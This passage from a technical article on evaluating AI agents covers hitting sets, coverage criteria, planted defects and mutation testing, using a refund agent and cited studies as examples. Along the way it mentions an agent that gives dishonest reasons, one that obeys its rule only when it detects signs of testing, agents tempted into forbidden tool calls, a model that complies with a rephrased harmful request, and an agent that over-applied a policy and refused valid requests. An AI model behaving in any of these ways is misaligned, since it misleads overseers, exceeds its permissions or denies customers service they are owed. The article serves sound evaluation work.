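To separate all four pairs, the evaluator has to keep at least one observation from every row. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the smallest one needs the least testing. The first three rows contain one observation each, so the evaluator cannot drop t1, t2 or t3. For the last row, the evaluator has to record the agent's reason in at least one case where it declines. The smallest set therefore has four observations. If the evaluator records the reason in t2 or t3, the four observations come from three test cases, and t4 is unnecessary.

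The smallest set can change with the question. If the shop wants to know only whether the agent pays the right refunds, the dishonest agent counts as correct, so the evaluator can stop recording reasons. If the shop wants to know only whether the agent gives money away, the decisions on t2 and t3 are enough, but that smaller suite would not distinguish the agent that never pays anyone from the one that follows the rule.

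An empty row means that none of the existing observations can separate that pair, so the evaluator has to write a new test. The agent that pays until day 40 would have an empty row.

The same table works for agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, if its entries are probabilities. The agent that checks identity nine times out of ten would have a 10% chance of paying on t3, and the rule-follower would have a 0% chance, so the design can separate the two given enough runs.

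### Seven policies and 36 observations

Luo and colleagues ran the same check on their seven policies for answering logic questions. Their full design has 36 observations per question, one for each combination of the three versions (original, different correct answer, irrelevant edit), the six letter assignments and the two ways of reading the answer. The evaluator either lets the model write a letter or compares the probabilities the model gives to the three letters.

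Only one of the seven policies has the property that the researchers wanted to measure. It answers the original correctly, changes its answer when the correct answer changes, keeps it after an irrelevant edit, and does all this with both ways of reading the answer and all six letter assignments. The original questions alone merge this ideal policy with the other six, while the full design separates all seven. The researchers also tried leaving out each component:

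| Component left out | A policy that then matches the ideal one |
|---|---|
| Version with a different correct answer | always keeps its original answer |
| Version with an irrelevant edit | changes its answer after any edit |
| Second way of reading the answer | fails only when it has to write the letter |
| Five of the six letter assignments | updates correctly only under some assignments |

Every component is therefore necessary, but the smallest hitting set contains only two of the 36 observations. One is a written answer to the version with a different correct answer, and the other is an answer to the irrelevant edit, read from the probabilities. Together they include both kinds of edit, both ways of reading the answer, and at least one letter assignment that exposes the shortcut in the last row. There are 26 such pairs of observations, and 25 of the 36 observations appear in none of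 them.

This small design is meant only to show whether a policy on the list is the ideal one, so it may not distinguish the six flawed policies from each other. If the evaluator loses either observation, at least one flawed policy again looks ideal. An evaluator who wants to diagnose faults, or who expects some errors in the records, should keep more of the 36.

Luo and colleagues then tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly. They answered the original correctly, updated correctly and kept their answer after the irrelevant edit, all three, in only 32.4% of cases. The second figure cannot exceed the first, because it also requires a correct original answer, but the theory does not predict the size of the gap. A second set of questions gave similar results, 64.6% and 33.1%.

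In an earlier pilot, the models failed mainly when an edit changed the correct answer. When they had answered the original question correctly, they kept their answer after an irrelevant edit 91.8% of the time, but updated it only 16.8% of the time when the correct answer changed. They mostly behaved like the policy that keeps its original answer, which accuracy on the original questions cannot distinguish from the ideal policy. Some of the difference between the two rates may reflect how the models react to the form of an edit, because one kind of edit replaced a fact and the other added one.

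### Longer lists

The general version of this task is the test cover problem in computer science, which is to find the fewest yes-or-no tests from a given collection that separate every pair of items in a set. It also arises in medical diagnosis and fault analysis. *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem* (Crowston, Gutin and colleagues, 2012) gives bounds on the number of tests needed. Separating n items takes at least log₂ n tests, rounded up, and if the full collection separates them all, some selection of at most n − 1 tests will too. For five behaviours, the minimum is therefore three or four tests. The refund example needs four observations, and those four happen to separate all ten pairs of behaviours.

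Finding the smallest selection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. For a short list, a computer can try every combination. For a longer one, an evaluator can use a greedy method, choosing the test that separates the most pairs of behaviours, then the one that separates the most remaining pairs, and so on. *A Tighter Analysis of Setcover Greedy Algorithm for Test Set* (2007) analyses how much larger than the minimum the resulting selection can be. With 40 behaviours there are 780 pairs, and if the smallest selection has ten tests, a standard bound guarantees that the greedy method will use at most 53. That is the worst case, and even a selection well above the minimum may take much less work than running every test.

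### Tests that change one input at a time

One common type of test changes an input by a known factor and measures how much the output changes. For these tests, an evaluator can check infinitely many behaviours at once instead of listing them. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) studies such tests using videos of a droplet falling past a ruler, where a model has to report the droplet's speed.

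A simpler version asks only how far the droplet moved. The correct answer is the distance in pixels times the number of millimetres per pixel, which the system has to read from the ruler. The evaluator can relabel the ruler so that each pixel stands for twice as many millimetres. Or the evaluator can enlarge the whole picture, ruler included, which doubles the distance in pixels and halves the millimetres per pixel. Three systems would report these distances in millimetres:

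| System | Original: 100 pixels at 0.5 mm | Relabelled: 100 pixels at 1 mm | Enlarged: 200 pixels at 0.25 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Ignores the ruler and assumes 0.5 mm | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Always answers 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Relabelling alone cannot distinguish the system that ignores the ruler from the one that ignores everything, and enlarging alone cannot distinguish the correct system from the one that ignores everything. The two changes together distinguish all three systems.

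The general result covers every system whose report has the form κ · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂, where m is the distance in pixels, c is the scale in millimetres per pixel and κ is a positive constant. The exponents show how strongly the report depends on each input. They are (1, 1) for the correct system, (1, 0) for the one that ignores the ruler and (0, 0) for the constant answer. If a change multiplies m by a₁ and c by a₂, the report changes by a factor r, where

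log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂.

Each change contributes one row (log a₁, log a₂) to a matrix U, and the equations for all the changes together are log r = Uθ. In base-2 logarithms, relabelling gives the row (0, 1) and enlarging gives (1, −1).

Two systems with exponents θ and θ′ produce the same results exactly when U(θ − θ′) = 0, which means that θ − θ′ is in the kernel of U, the set of vectors that U maps to zero. For relabelling alone, the kernel contains every vector (t, 0), so systems with exponents (1, 0) and (0, 0) produce the same results. For enlarging alone, it contains every vector (t, t), so systems with exponents (1, 1) and (0, 0) produce the same results. With both rows, the kernel contains only the zero vector, so the evaluator can solve for the exponents. For example, if a system's answer rises by 41% after relabelling and does not change after enlarging, then θ₂ = 0.5 and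 θ₁ − θ₂ = 0, so both exponents are 0.5.

With n inputs, the evaluator needs n changes whose rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Making the same change larger doesn't help. If the evaluator multiplies the ruler's scale by ten instead of two, the new row is a multiple of (0, 1), and the evaluator still can't tell the same systems apart. However, one change can be enough for a question about one input. Relabelling alone gives θ₂, which shows whether the system uses the ruler, but not whether it uses the video.

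All of this applies only to log-linear systems, whose reports follow the formula above. Suppose a system instead averages its measurement with a fixed guess of 50 mm. If relabelling raises the measurement from 50 to 100 mm, the report rises from 50 to 75 mm, a factor of 1.5. If it raises the measurement from 200 to 400 mm, the report rises from 125 to 225 mm, a factor of 1.8. No single exponent describes this system, because the effect of doubling the measurement depends on its starting value.

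The assumption failed in the researchers' own experiment with a real model. They ran all three changes that the speed task requires on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Halving the ruler's scale implied an exponent of +0.33, while doubling it implied −0.31, so the researchers could not use the theory to tell which inputs the model used. The theory also does not apply to agents that make yes-or-no decisions, such as the refund agent, so the evaluator still needs a table of behaviours for them.

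### What a system can score without reading the input

Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated the best score a system could get without looking at the ruler. They asked the models for the spacing of the ruler's marks under three equally common conditions: the true spacing, half of it and double it. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10%. The three values are so far apart that a fixed answer can be right in at most one condition, so the best possible score is 1/3, which a system can get by always giving one of the three values. Guessing at random does no better on average because it is a mixture of fixed answers.

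In general, when the conditions are far enough apart, the limit is the share of tests in the most common condition. This limit applies to any system that ignores the ruler, log-linear or not, as long as nothing else in the input reveals the condition. If half the tests had shown the true spacing, the limit would have been 50%.

The three models in the experiment scored 0 out of 243, 1 out of 240 and 0 out of 243. They nearly always answered with a round number, 0.5 or 1 mm, while the true spacing was 1.5875 mm (a sixteenth of an inch). When the researchers told the models to give the true spacing whatever the video showed, each model scored exactly 1/3. A system that ignores the ruler can therefore score 0 or 1/3, depending on the number it gives by default. A score has to be clearly above 1/3 to show that a system reads the ruler. With 243 independent answers, a system would need a true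 success rate of about 41% to have an 80% chance of passing that test.

The refund suite has a much higher limit, 75%, because three of its four cases call for a refusal. Adding two cases like t1, with verified customers and recent orders, balances the suite at three refunds and three refusals. An agent that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, while the agent that ignores identity and the agent that ignores the date each score 83%. The mean now separates the agent that declines everything from those two, but it still doesn't separate them from each other.

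### How far to trust the list

The check covers only the behaviours the evaluator thinks of. If nobody thinks of an agent that pays until day 40, the table will show no collision and the suite will look sound.

Ahmadi Achachlouei reports that earlier versions of the bank suite passed all of their own checks (15 of 15, 41 of 41 and 62 of 62) while containing a total of nine defects that reviews found later. The study tested the current version with 16 deliberately faulty copies that recreated these defects, and three went unnoticed until someone added checks aimed at them. Systematic searches also miss things. In the system-card study, the software that selected relevant sections found only 10 of 15, although none of the five it missed contained a claim that the researchers could have tested by looking for refusals.

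Luo and colleagues accept the limitation and claim their result only for the seven policies, adding that other policies might require more observations. This is a fair reply, but it means the check is better at rejecting a design than at approving one. A collision remains however many behaviours the evaluator adds to the list, because the original pair will still give the same observations. But a table with no collisions can gain one when a behaviour is added. For instance, t4 was unnecessary for telling the five refund agents apart, but it becomes necessary if the list includes an agent that pays when both conditions hold or both fail.

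Some behaviours added to the list can't be told apart from the others by running more tests of the same kind. For example, if every test contains signs of testing, more such tests won't distinguish an agent that always follows the rule from one that follows it only when it notices those signs.

Evaluators can rely less on imagination by generating the list of behaviours mechanically. If an agent's decision depends only on whether the customer is verified and whether the order is at most 30 days old, there are four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 possible decision rules. Testing all four combinations separates all 16 rules, including ones nobody would think of. Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion rules, but the evaluator does not have to list the rules, because testing the 32 combinations separates every pair. These tests still miss the agent that pays until day 40,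 because its decision depends on more than whether the order is over 30 days old. To catch it, the evaluator has to divide the order's age more finely, for example by treating days 31 to 40 as a separate range.

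## Choosing what to cover and reading a coverage figure

A coverage criterion lists what a suite should test, such as every combination of identity and date. A coverage figure is the share of that list tested so far. The same suite can cover all of one list and very little of another, so a figure such as 80% means little until the reader knows what is on the list. An evaluator wants a list where skipping any item would leave the suite unable to distinguish two behaviours.

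### Branches, conditions and combinations

The refund rule fits in one line of code: pay if the customer is verified and the order is at most 30 days old. Programmers call the whole expression a decision and each of its two parts a condition. Branch coverage requires only that the tests produce both outcomes, so t1, where the agent should pay, plus any one of the other three cases is enough. All-combinations coverage requires every combination of true and false conditions, which takes 2ⁿ tests for n conditions, or four here.

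Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) lies between the two. For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes under the rule. For identity, t1 and t3 are such a pair. Both orders are 10 days old, but only the customer in t1 is verified and should get a refund. For the date, the pair is t1 and t2. The fourth case cannot belong to a pair, because changing just one of its conditions gives t2 or t3, where the right answer is still to decline. MC/DC therefore requires exactly t1, t2 and t3.

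The table shows what each criterion achieves if the evaluator records only the agent's decisions. Of the 16 possible decision rules, 15 are wrong, and the last column counts how many of those 15 still give the right answer on every test used.

| Tests | Criterion satisfied | Classes among the five behaviours | Wrong rules that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1, t4 | branch | 2 | 3 |
| t1, t2 | branch | 3 | 3 |
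| t1, t2, t3 | MC/DC | 4 | 1 |
| t1, t2, t3, t4 | all combinations | 4 | 0 |

Adding t4 raises combination coverage from 3/4 to 4/4, but it doesn't separate the five behaviours any further, and it catches only the one remaining wrong rule.

As the number of conditions grows, MC/DC saves more tests but can miss more faults. For five conditions joined by "and", it needs six tests instead of 32. About 67 million (2²⁶) of the 4.3 billion possible decision rules give the right answer on all six. Nearly all of those rules are bizarre, and the six tests catch any agent that ignores or reverses a single condition. A tester who chooses MC/DC assumes that the real faults are of that simple kind.

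One criterion *subsumes* another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. All-combinations coverage subsumes MC/DC, which subsumes branch coverage. A suite that satisfies a stronger criterion does not necessarily find more faults, because that also depends on the inputs. Two tests with verified customers, one on day 10 and one on day 35, satisfy only branch coverage, but they catch the agent that pays out until day 40. The four original cases satisfy all-combinations coverage but miss it, because their later orders are 45 days old.

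### One input for a whole class

Using day 45 to represent every late order relies on the assumption behind input classes, that one member can represent all the others. This assumption holds for an agent that follows the rule but not for the one that pays until day 40, so it can fail for the faulty systems the tests are supposed to find.

Hamlet and Taylor made a broader criticism in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). They compared partition testing with drawing inputs at random, and found that partition testing was better only when testers drew the classes narrowly around likely faults. They argued that passing the usual kind of partition test gives little reason to trust a program.

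Suppose, for example, that verified customers' orders are spread evenly over days 1 to 90, and the agent wrongly pays on days 31 to 40. A tester who draws one order from each of two classes, days 1 to 30 and days 31 to 90, has a 17% chance (10/60) of finding the fault. Drawing two orders at random from the whole range gives a 21% chance, because either order can fall on days 31 to 40. If the tester makes days 31 to 40 a separate class, drawing one order from each of the three classes always finds the fault, while three random draws find it 30% of the time.

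The evaluator can often improve a suite by moving existing tests to the boundary instead of adding more. If t1 and t3 use day 30, and t2 uses day 31, the suite still satisfies MC/DC, and it now catches every agent whose only fault is a cut-off in the wrong place. Wording is harder to test this way because requests have no obvious boundary. The system-card study found that a model can refuse a harmful request but comply with a rephrased version, so its response to one phrasing is weak evidence of how it will respond to others.

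### Coverage and fault detection

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether software test suites with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected. When they ignored the number of tests in a suite, coverage and fault detection were closely related, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95.

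But larger suites tend to have both more coverage and more detections. When the researchers compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations always fell, usually to a low to moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

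Stricter criteria were hardly more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured statement, branch and all-combinations coverage, and suites that ranked high on one ranked high on the others. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, and they suggest that this may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. But they did not measure MC/DC, and their random suites rarely reached the very high coverage at which some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship.

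Six years later Holmes co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding the number of tests fixed, as this kind of study does, is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a defect, rather than drawing 100 at random from a pool, so coverage and size grow together. Fixing size therefore leaves little variation in coverage, and coverage's correlation with fault detection has to shrink.

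They add a statistical objection that applies to studies of single real faults, where the outcome is simply found or not found. If a proportion p of suites find the fault and coverage is normally distributed, the highest possible correlation between the two is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. This is about 0.80 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 90% do. A researcher could therefore observe the strongest possible relationship and still describe it as moderate. One of their examples is a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect a particular fault. A random tenth of the pool has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. This objection does not affect the 2014 result, since Inozemtseva and Holmes counted detections over thousands of faults, but the objection about fixing the size does.

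Researchers still cite the 2014 study as evidence that coverage is a weak proxy for fault detection, as Sion and April (2026) do in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. The reply weakens that reading, but it does not show that high coverage guarantees fault detection. Low coverage is informative on either view, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs. The figure is most reliable for finding what a suite has left out, and much less reliable for ranking two suites of similar size.

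### Neuron coverage

Since a language model's behaviour isn't written as readable branches, some researchers have tried measuring coverage of its neurons instead. A neuron here is one of the many numbers the model computes while processing a text. The simplest form of neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose value exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Other versions divide each neuron's range into intervals, or count values outside the range seen in training.

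In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these criteria on older open models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They made small edits to 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, producing one set that the model misclassified and another that it still classified correctly. If neuron coverage measured the ability to reveal errors, adding the misclassified set should have raised coverage clearly more than adding the other. The difference was only 0.32%, so nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind. With the lowest threshold, the original texts already activated every neuron in BERT, so coverage was 100% before the researchers added any misclassified texts.

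The criteria were better at measuring variety. On classification tasks, they ranked test sets correctly by how varied the texts were in 26 of 33 comparisons, and by how evenly the sets represented different categories in 30 of 33. They also helped somewhat in finding errors. Random edits produced 1,589 wrong answers in 10,000 attempts. Keeping the edits that raised the simplest coverage measure produced 1,604, and combining three measures produced 2,045.

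An evaluator with access to a model's internals could therefore use neuron coverage to check whether a set of prompts is repetitive. Neuron coverage is much less useful for working out which behaviours a suite separates. An evaluator who knows that two refund agents each activate 95% of their neurons still does not know whether either checks identity or gives honest reasons.

### Tools, permissions and handoffs

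A list of an agent's permissions is shorter, and people can read it. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) study systems in which several agents share a job and hand customers over to one another. Their method extracts from the program a list of every agent, the tools each agent may and must not use, and every permitted handoff.

The main example is an airline customer service system with three agents. One directs customers, another answers common questions and the third changes seats. The last two each have one tool, which the other agents must not use. The list has 13 items: three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four handoffs. Two ordinary conversations, one about baggage and one about a seat, can cover all the agents, permitted tool uses and handoffs. That is nine of the 13 items, or 69%, and the four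 left uncovered are the forbidden tool uses.

Prohibitions need separate tests. A conversation about baggage in which the question-answering agent never uses the seat tool does not show what the agent would do if a customer asked it for a window seat. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a prohibition as covered only if the record contains an explicit event, such as a refusal, a blocked call or an attempt to use the tool.

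They extracted 403 items from ten such systems and used a language model to write requests aimed at the tool uses and handoffs, with up to five attempts for each. The requests triggered about seven in ten of the permitted tool uses. In a separate test of the 248 prohibitions, requests designed to tempt an agent led it to attempt a forbidden call in 23 cases (9%). That rate depends heavily on one system, with 12 agents and 12 tools, which accounted for 132 of the 248 prohibitions. All results come from single runs with one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and simulated tools.

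A list of tools can still be too coarse. If the refund tool is one item on the list for the shop's agent, a single refund covers it, even if the money goes to an unverified customer. The list needs two items to distinguish an agent that ignores identity from one that follows the rule. One is that the agent uses the tool after verification, and the other is that it declines to use the tool when verification fails.

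Combining several lists into one figure hides such gaps again. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including the share of tools tested and the share of intended language models tested, using their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product). A low value for any one list reduces this figure more than it would reduce an ordinary average. With four values of 90% and one of 10%, the geometric mean is 58% and the ordinary average is 74%, but neither number shows which list is at 10%.

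### The code around the model

Every agent has ordinary code around its language model. This *harness* interprets the model's output, runs tools, stores the conversation and enforces limits. Traditional coverage criteria apply to it directly because it has lines and branches. A fault in the harness can change the agent's behaviour even if the model's output is correct.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agents. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool request and decides whether to allow it. On average, such code makes up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches. Existing tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches, and detected 34% of the faults the researchers planted there. Results varied widely between agents. Tests for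 RD-Agent, a research agent, ran 5% of the lines and detected 4% of the faults, while tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, ran 93% of the lines and detected 71% of the faults.

Ranking the ten agents by line coverage gives almost the same order as ranking them by faults detected. Only SWE-agent and Browser Use, which are next to each other in both rankings, swap places. Coverage was therefore a good guide to detection across projects, although the comparison does not control for the number of tests. Some of the agreement is also unavoidable, because tests cannot detect faults in lines they never run. Tests never reached 38% of the planted faults, and they ran the code containing another 26% without any test failing, so running faulty code did not always reveal the fault.

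The averages also don't show which decisions went untested. The researchers sampled 700 branch conditions and found that tests had exercised every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25%, and none for about half. Coverage was highest where the possibilities were explicit. Tests fully covered 38% of the conditions that handle tool requests and half of those that enforce a policy, although the sample included only 30 policy checks. They fully covered only 18% of the conditions for recovering from errors and 14% of those for coordinating the agent's work, which often depend on a long history that is hard to recreate.

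Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for the uncovered code. It found 122 faults in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. This is good evidence for using coverage to decide where to look next. However, the tests replace the language model with prepared outputs, so even complete coverage of the harness would not show how the real model behaves.

### Seven planted defects and a ceiling on the score

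Evaluators can test the model and its harness together by generating a suite from the agent's written policy. A language model extracts the policy's requirements, invents customers with different characteristics (personas) and writes scenarios that combine the requirements and personas. Yadav (2026) did this in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* for the airline and retail versions of τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark.

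For each version, the generator extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each: a routine request, an edge case and an adversarial but harmless request. These 90 scenarios cover 100% of the combinations of requirement and scenario type. But the generator also wrote eight personas, and including them raises the number of combinations to 720, of which 90 scenarios can cover at most 12.5%. The coverage figure therefore depends on whether personas are counted.

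Yadav then planted seven defects in the airline agent, one at a time, and ran the agent on the 90 generated scenarios and 50 hand-written tasks. A suite counted as detecting a defect if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and a 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. The generated suite detected one of the seven defects, and the hand-written suite none.

Much of this outcome was predictable before the faulty agents ran. If a defect affects only certain tests and the intact agent passes b of them, the defect can turn at most b passes into failures. In a suite of N tests, it can therefore lower the pass rate by at most b/N, which Yadav calls the ceiling. The table gives the ceilings and the observed falls in percentage points. A negative fall means the pass rate rose, and a dash means the study gives no ceiling.

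| Planted defect | Hand-written: ceiling | Hand-written: fall | Generated: ceiling | Generated: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation clause | 4 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Reverse one policy condition | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove the tool for cancelling reservations | 6 | −4 | 9 | 8 |
| Rename a parameter of one tool | – | 12 | – | 10 |
| Always transfer the customer to a person | 10 | −2 | 10 | 14 |
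| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | – | 14 | 49 | 2 |
| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | – | −8 | – | −4 |

Five of the defects have a ceiling, and for four of them it is at or below the ten-point threshold on both suites. If the threshold were five points, only the deleted clause would have a ceiling under it on both suites. The lower threshold would have added just one detection, the renamed parameter on the generated suite. Other falls were too uncertain to count because the confidence intervals for the hand-written tasks extended about 15 points either way.

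For example, seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involve the cancellation tool, but the intact agent passes only three of them. The other four already fail, so removing the tool cannot make them worse. This gives b = 3, N = 50 and a ceiling of 3/50 = 0.06, or six points.

After Yadav removed the tool, all three tasks went from passing to failing. Yet the total rose from 25 passes to 27, because the 43 tasks that do not involve the tool went from 22 passes to 27. The whole-suite score therefore improved slightly even though one function was completely broken. Similarly, in the retail version, removing the tool for exchanging items caused all six affected passes to fail, while the total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

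On the seven tasks that involve the cancellation tool, the pass rate falls by 43 points, with an interval that excludes zero. Yadav ran each of these tasks three more times. The agent without the tool failed all 21 runs, but the intact agent passed only three, all on the same task. The fall in these runs is 14 points, so the breakage was real, but the first estimate of its size was partly due to chance.

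Scoring the affected tests separately can also reveal an accidental improvement. After the cancellation clause was deleted, the agent scored 31 points higher on the 13 hand-written tasks that involve it. With the clause in place, the agent had applied it too broadly and refused requests it should have granted. A whole-suite average shows only the net effect of such improvements and the damage elsewhere.

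### When a defect shows up outside its cells

The ceiling assumes that the evaluator knows which tests a defect can affect. This assumption fails for the agent that always transfers customers to a person. In the retail version, none of the hand-written tasks used in the study involve escalation in their instructions or grading criteria, so the traced coverage and the ceiling are both zero. The suite still detected the defect, with a fall of 17 points, because the agent gave up on customers whose requests had nothing to do with escalation. A suite can therefore detect a defect even when its coverage on a list made from the requirements is zero.

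The grader also affected whether the defect was visible. The pass rate did not change on the generated retail scenarios where a program checks the final state of the database, but it fell by 20 points when a language model graded the conversations. In many scenarios the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so the program passes an agent that transfers the customer straight away as well as one that correctly decides to do nothing. The original τ-bench has the same weakness.

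Varying the scenarios made the forced transfers slightly easier to detect. A set of 30 routine airline requests detected none of the seven defects. Of 20 mixed sets drawn at the same size, five detected the forced transfers and one detected another defect. The effect of adding personas was unclear, partly because the sets with more personas also contained more tests.

These results come from two versions of one benchmark family and one agent model, which also played the customers and graded the conversations. Yadav ran most scenarios once per configuration and planted one example of each type of defect, with only two types repeated in the retail version. Yadav decided to score the affected tests separately only after the first results. The ceiling is arithmetic and does not depend on these choices, but the share of defects that fall below it could be very different for another agent. The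 whole study cost about $7 in model use, so repeating it with more runs would be cheap.

### Choosing a criterion and scoring by cell

The list of behaviours from the design stage is the best guide to what to cover. For each pair of behaviours that the evaluation should separate, the coverage criterion should require at least one test on which they differ. MC/DC does this for an explicit rule such as the shop's refund policy, if the likely faults are missing or reversed conditions. Permission coverage does it for agents that misuse tools. For a fault such as constant escalation, Yadav suggests using the transcripts to define cells by what the agent does, such as whether it transfers the customer or calls a certain tool. This would have put the forced transfers in their own cell, but Yadav has not tested the idea.

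Coverage figures are easier to interpret as counts from a named list, such as "nine of 13 permission items, with no prohibitions tested". Sion and April propose a similar format for reports on software written by AI agents. Each requirement gets its own status (verified, partially verified, violated or not verified). They leave out an overall score because they see no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence.

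Scores should be broken down by the same cells. Suppose an evaluator divides a suite into separate groups of tests, each sensitive to a different defect, and watches for a drop of more than ten points in the overall pass rate. A group can cause such a drop only if it contains more than a tenth of the tests, so at most nine groups can be that large. Doubling the number of tests in every group does not change the largest drop each can cause, because each group's share of the suite stays the same. If a suite has 30 equally weighted requirements, one could go from always passing to always failing and lower the total by only 3.3 points.

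Chance affects scores more when they are calculated by cell, because each cell contains few tests. If an evaluator checks 30 cells independently, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. A change in one cell is therefore best treated as a reason to run that cell again. When the developers have just edited a tool, the evaluator can start with the cells that involve it. Running Yadav's seven cancellation tasks seven times each takes 49 runs, one fewer than running the whole hand-written suite once.

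## Planting known changes and counting how many the suite notices

A test can run in every cell on a coverage list and still be unable to detect a fault there. An evaluator can check this directly by planting a fault, running the suite and seeing whether the result changes, as Yadav did with seven defects. Mutation testing does this systematically. The evaluator makes many copies of the system, each with one known change, and counts how many of these mutants get a different result from the original.

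Running a mutant also checks the evaluator's written list of behaviours. In the table for the refund agent, the evaluator predicted what an agent without an identity check would do in each case. Running the mutant shows what it actually does, which may differ because nobody can reliably predict how a language model will act after a sentence is removed from its instructions.

### Where the idea came from

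Tests that uncover simple errors in a program often uncover much more complex ones too, as DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). They called this the coupling effect. It suggests that we can judge a set of tests by planting simple errors and counting how many the tests find.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out the reasoning in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. They assume that a competent programmer wrote the program, so it is either correct or close to a program that is. The tester then has to rule out the close alternatives. If the program gives the right output on every test, any alternative that gives a different output on at least one test is wrong. Once the tests have ruled out every close alternative that behaves differently from the program, the program must be correct.

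There are usually too many close alternatives to run, so testers make only mutants with a single change and rely on the coupling effect for the rest. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) states this effect as the assumption that a test set adequate for a program's single mutations is adequate for all of its mutants. "Adequate" is relative to a list of alternatives, as Budd and Angluin defined it in 1982.

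In that strict form, the coupling assumption has exceptions, so it is better treated as a tendency. Budd and colleagues proved it for some simple programs but also found a counterexample. One program acts when its first and third conditions match (both true or both false), and another acts when its second and fourth conditions match. Eight of the 16 inputs are enough to kill every single-change mutant of the first program, yet the two programs agree on all eight. The refund suite has a similar gap without t4, because the other three cases kill the simple faults but miss an agent that pays when both conditions hold or both fail.

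The competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that faulty programs are usually close to correct ones, fits the prompts, tool settings and code around a language model, because people write and edit them. It fits the trained model less well, because training sets the model's weights and the resulting faults may look nothing like one small edit to a correct system. A high mutation score is direct evidence only about the kinds of change the evaluator planted.

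### The procedure

For an AI system, the work has seven steps:

1. Run the suite several times on the unmodified system, and set aside any tests that it fails.
2. Choose the kinds of change to plant, called operators, using the list of behaviours that the evaluation should separate.
3. Make the mutants, with one change in each.
4. Probe each mutant with an input from outside the suite, to check that its behaviour has changed.
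5. Run the suite several times on each mutant.
6. Count a mutant as killed only if its results differ from the original's by more than chance would explain.
7. Read the transcripts of the survivors and find out why the suite missed them.

The baseline in step 1 matters because a test that already fails cannot reveal a planted fault. Most of the cancellation tasks in Yadav's airline suite had this problem. muteval, an open-source tool for mutation testing of language-model applications, gives no score if the original system fails its own suite.

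Operators can change any part of the system that the evaluator controls:

| Part of the system | Possible changes | Real mistake that this imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | delete a sentence, turn "don't" into "do", weaken "must" | an editor drops or garbles a rule |
| Tools | remove a tool, make it return an error or the wrong data | a service breaks or changes |
| Permissions | lift a restriction, or add one | someone changes a policy carelessly |
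| Context | cut a document short, remove it, swap it for another | a search returns the wrong material |
| Handoffs between agents | delete, redirect or reverse one | a developer connects the wrong specialist |
| Model | substitute a weaker one | a supplier or a budget changes |

For the refund agent, deleting the sentence about identity should produce the agent that ignores identity. Deleting the whole prompt would be a poor choice because almost any test would detect it. Mutants this easy to detect raise the score without showing anything about the suite. Zhu and colleagues report the same problem with early attempts to mutate written specifications, where replacing a whole clause with "true" or "false" mostly produced mutants that were trivial to detect.

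Bergadano and Gunetti go further and argue that no general-purpose set of alternatives is useful, because every program has its own weaknesses and likely errors. That may be too strong, since a generic operator such as "delete a sentence" will find some gaps in most suites. But that operator won't produce an agent that pays out until day 40; someone has to think of changing the number.

### Checking that a mutant behaves differently

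Deleting an instruction from a prompt may not change the model's behaviour. A model that has learned to be careful with money might still ask for proof of identity without being told to. In that case, getting the same result for the mutant as for the original is not a fault in the suite.

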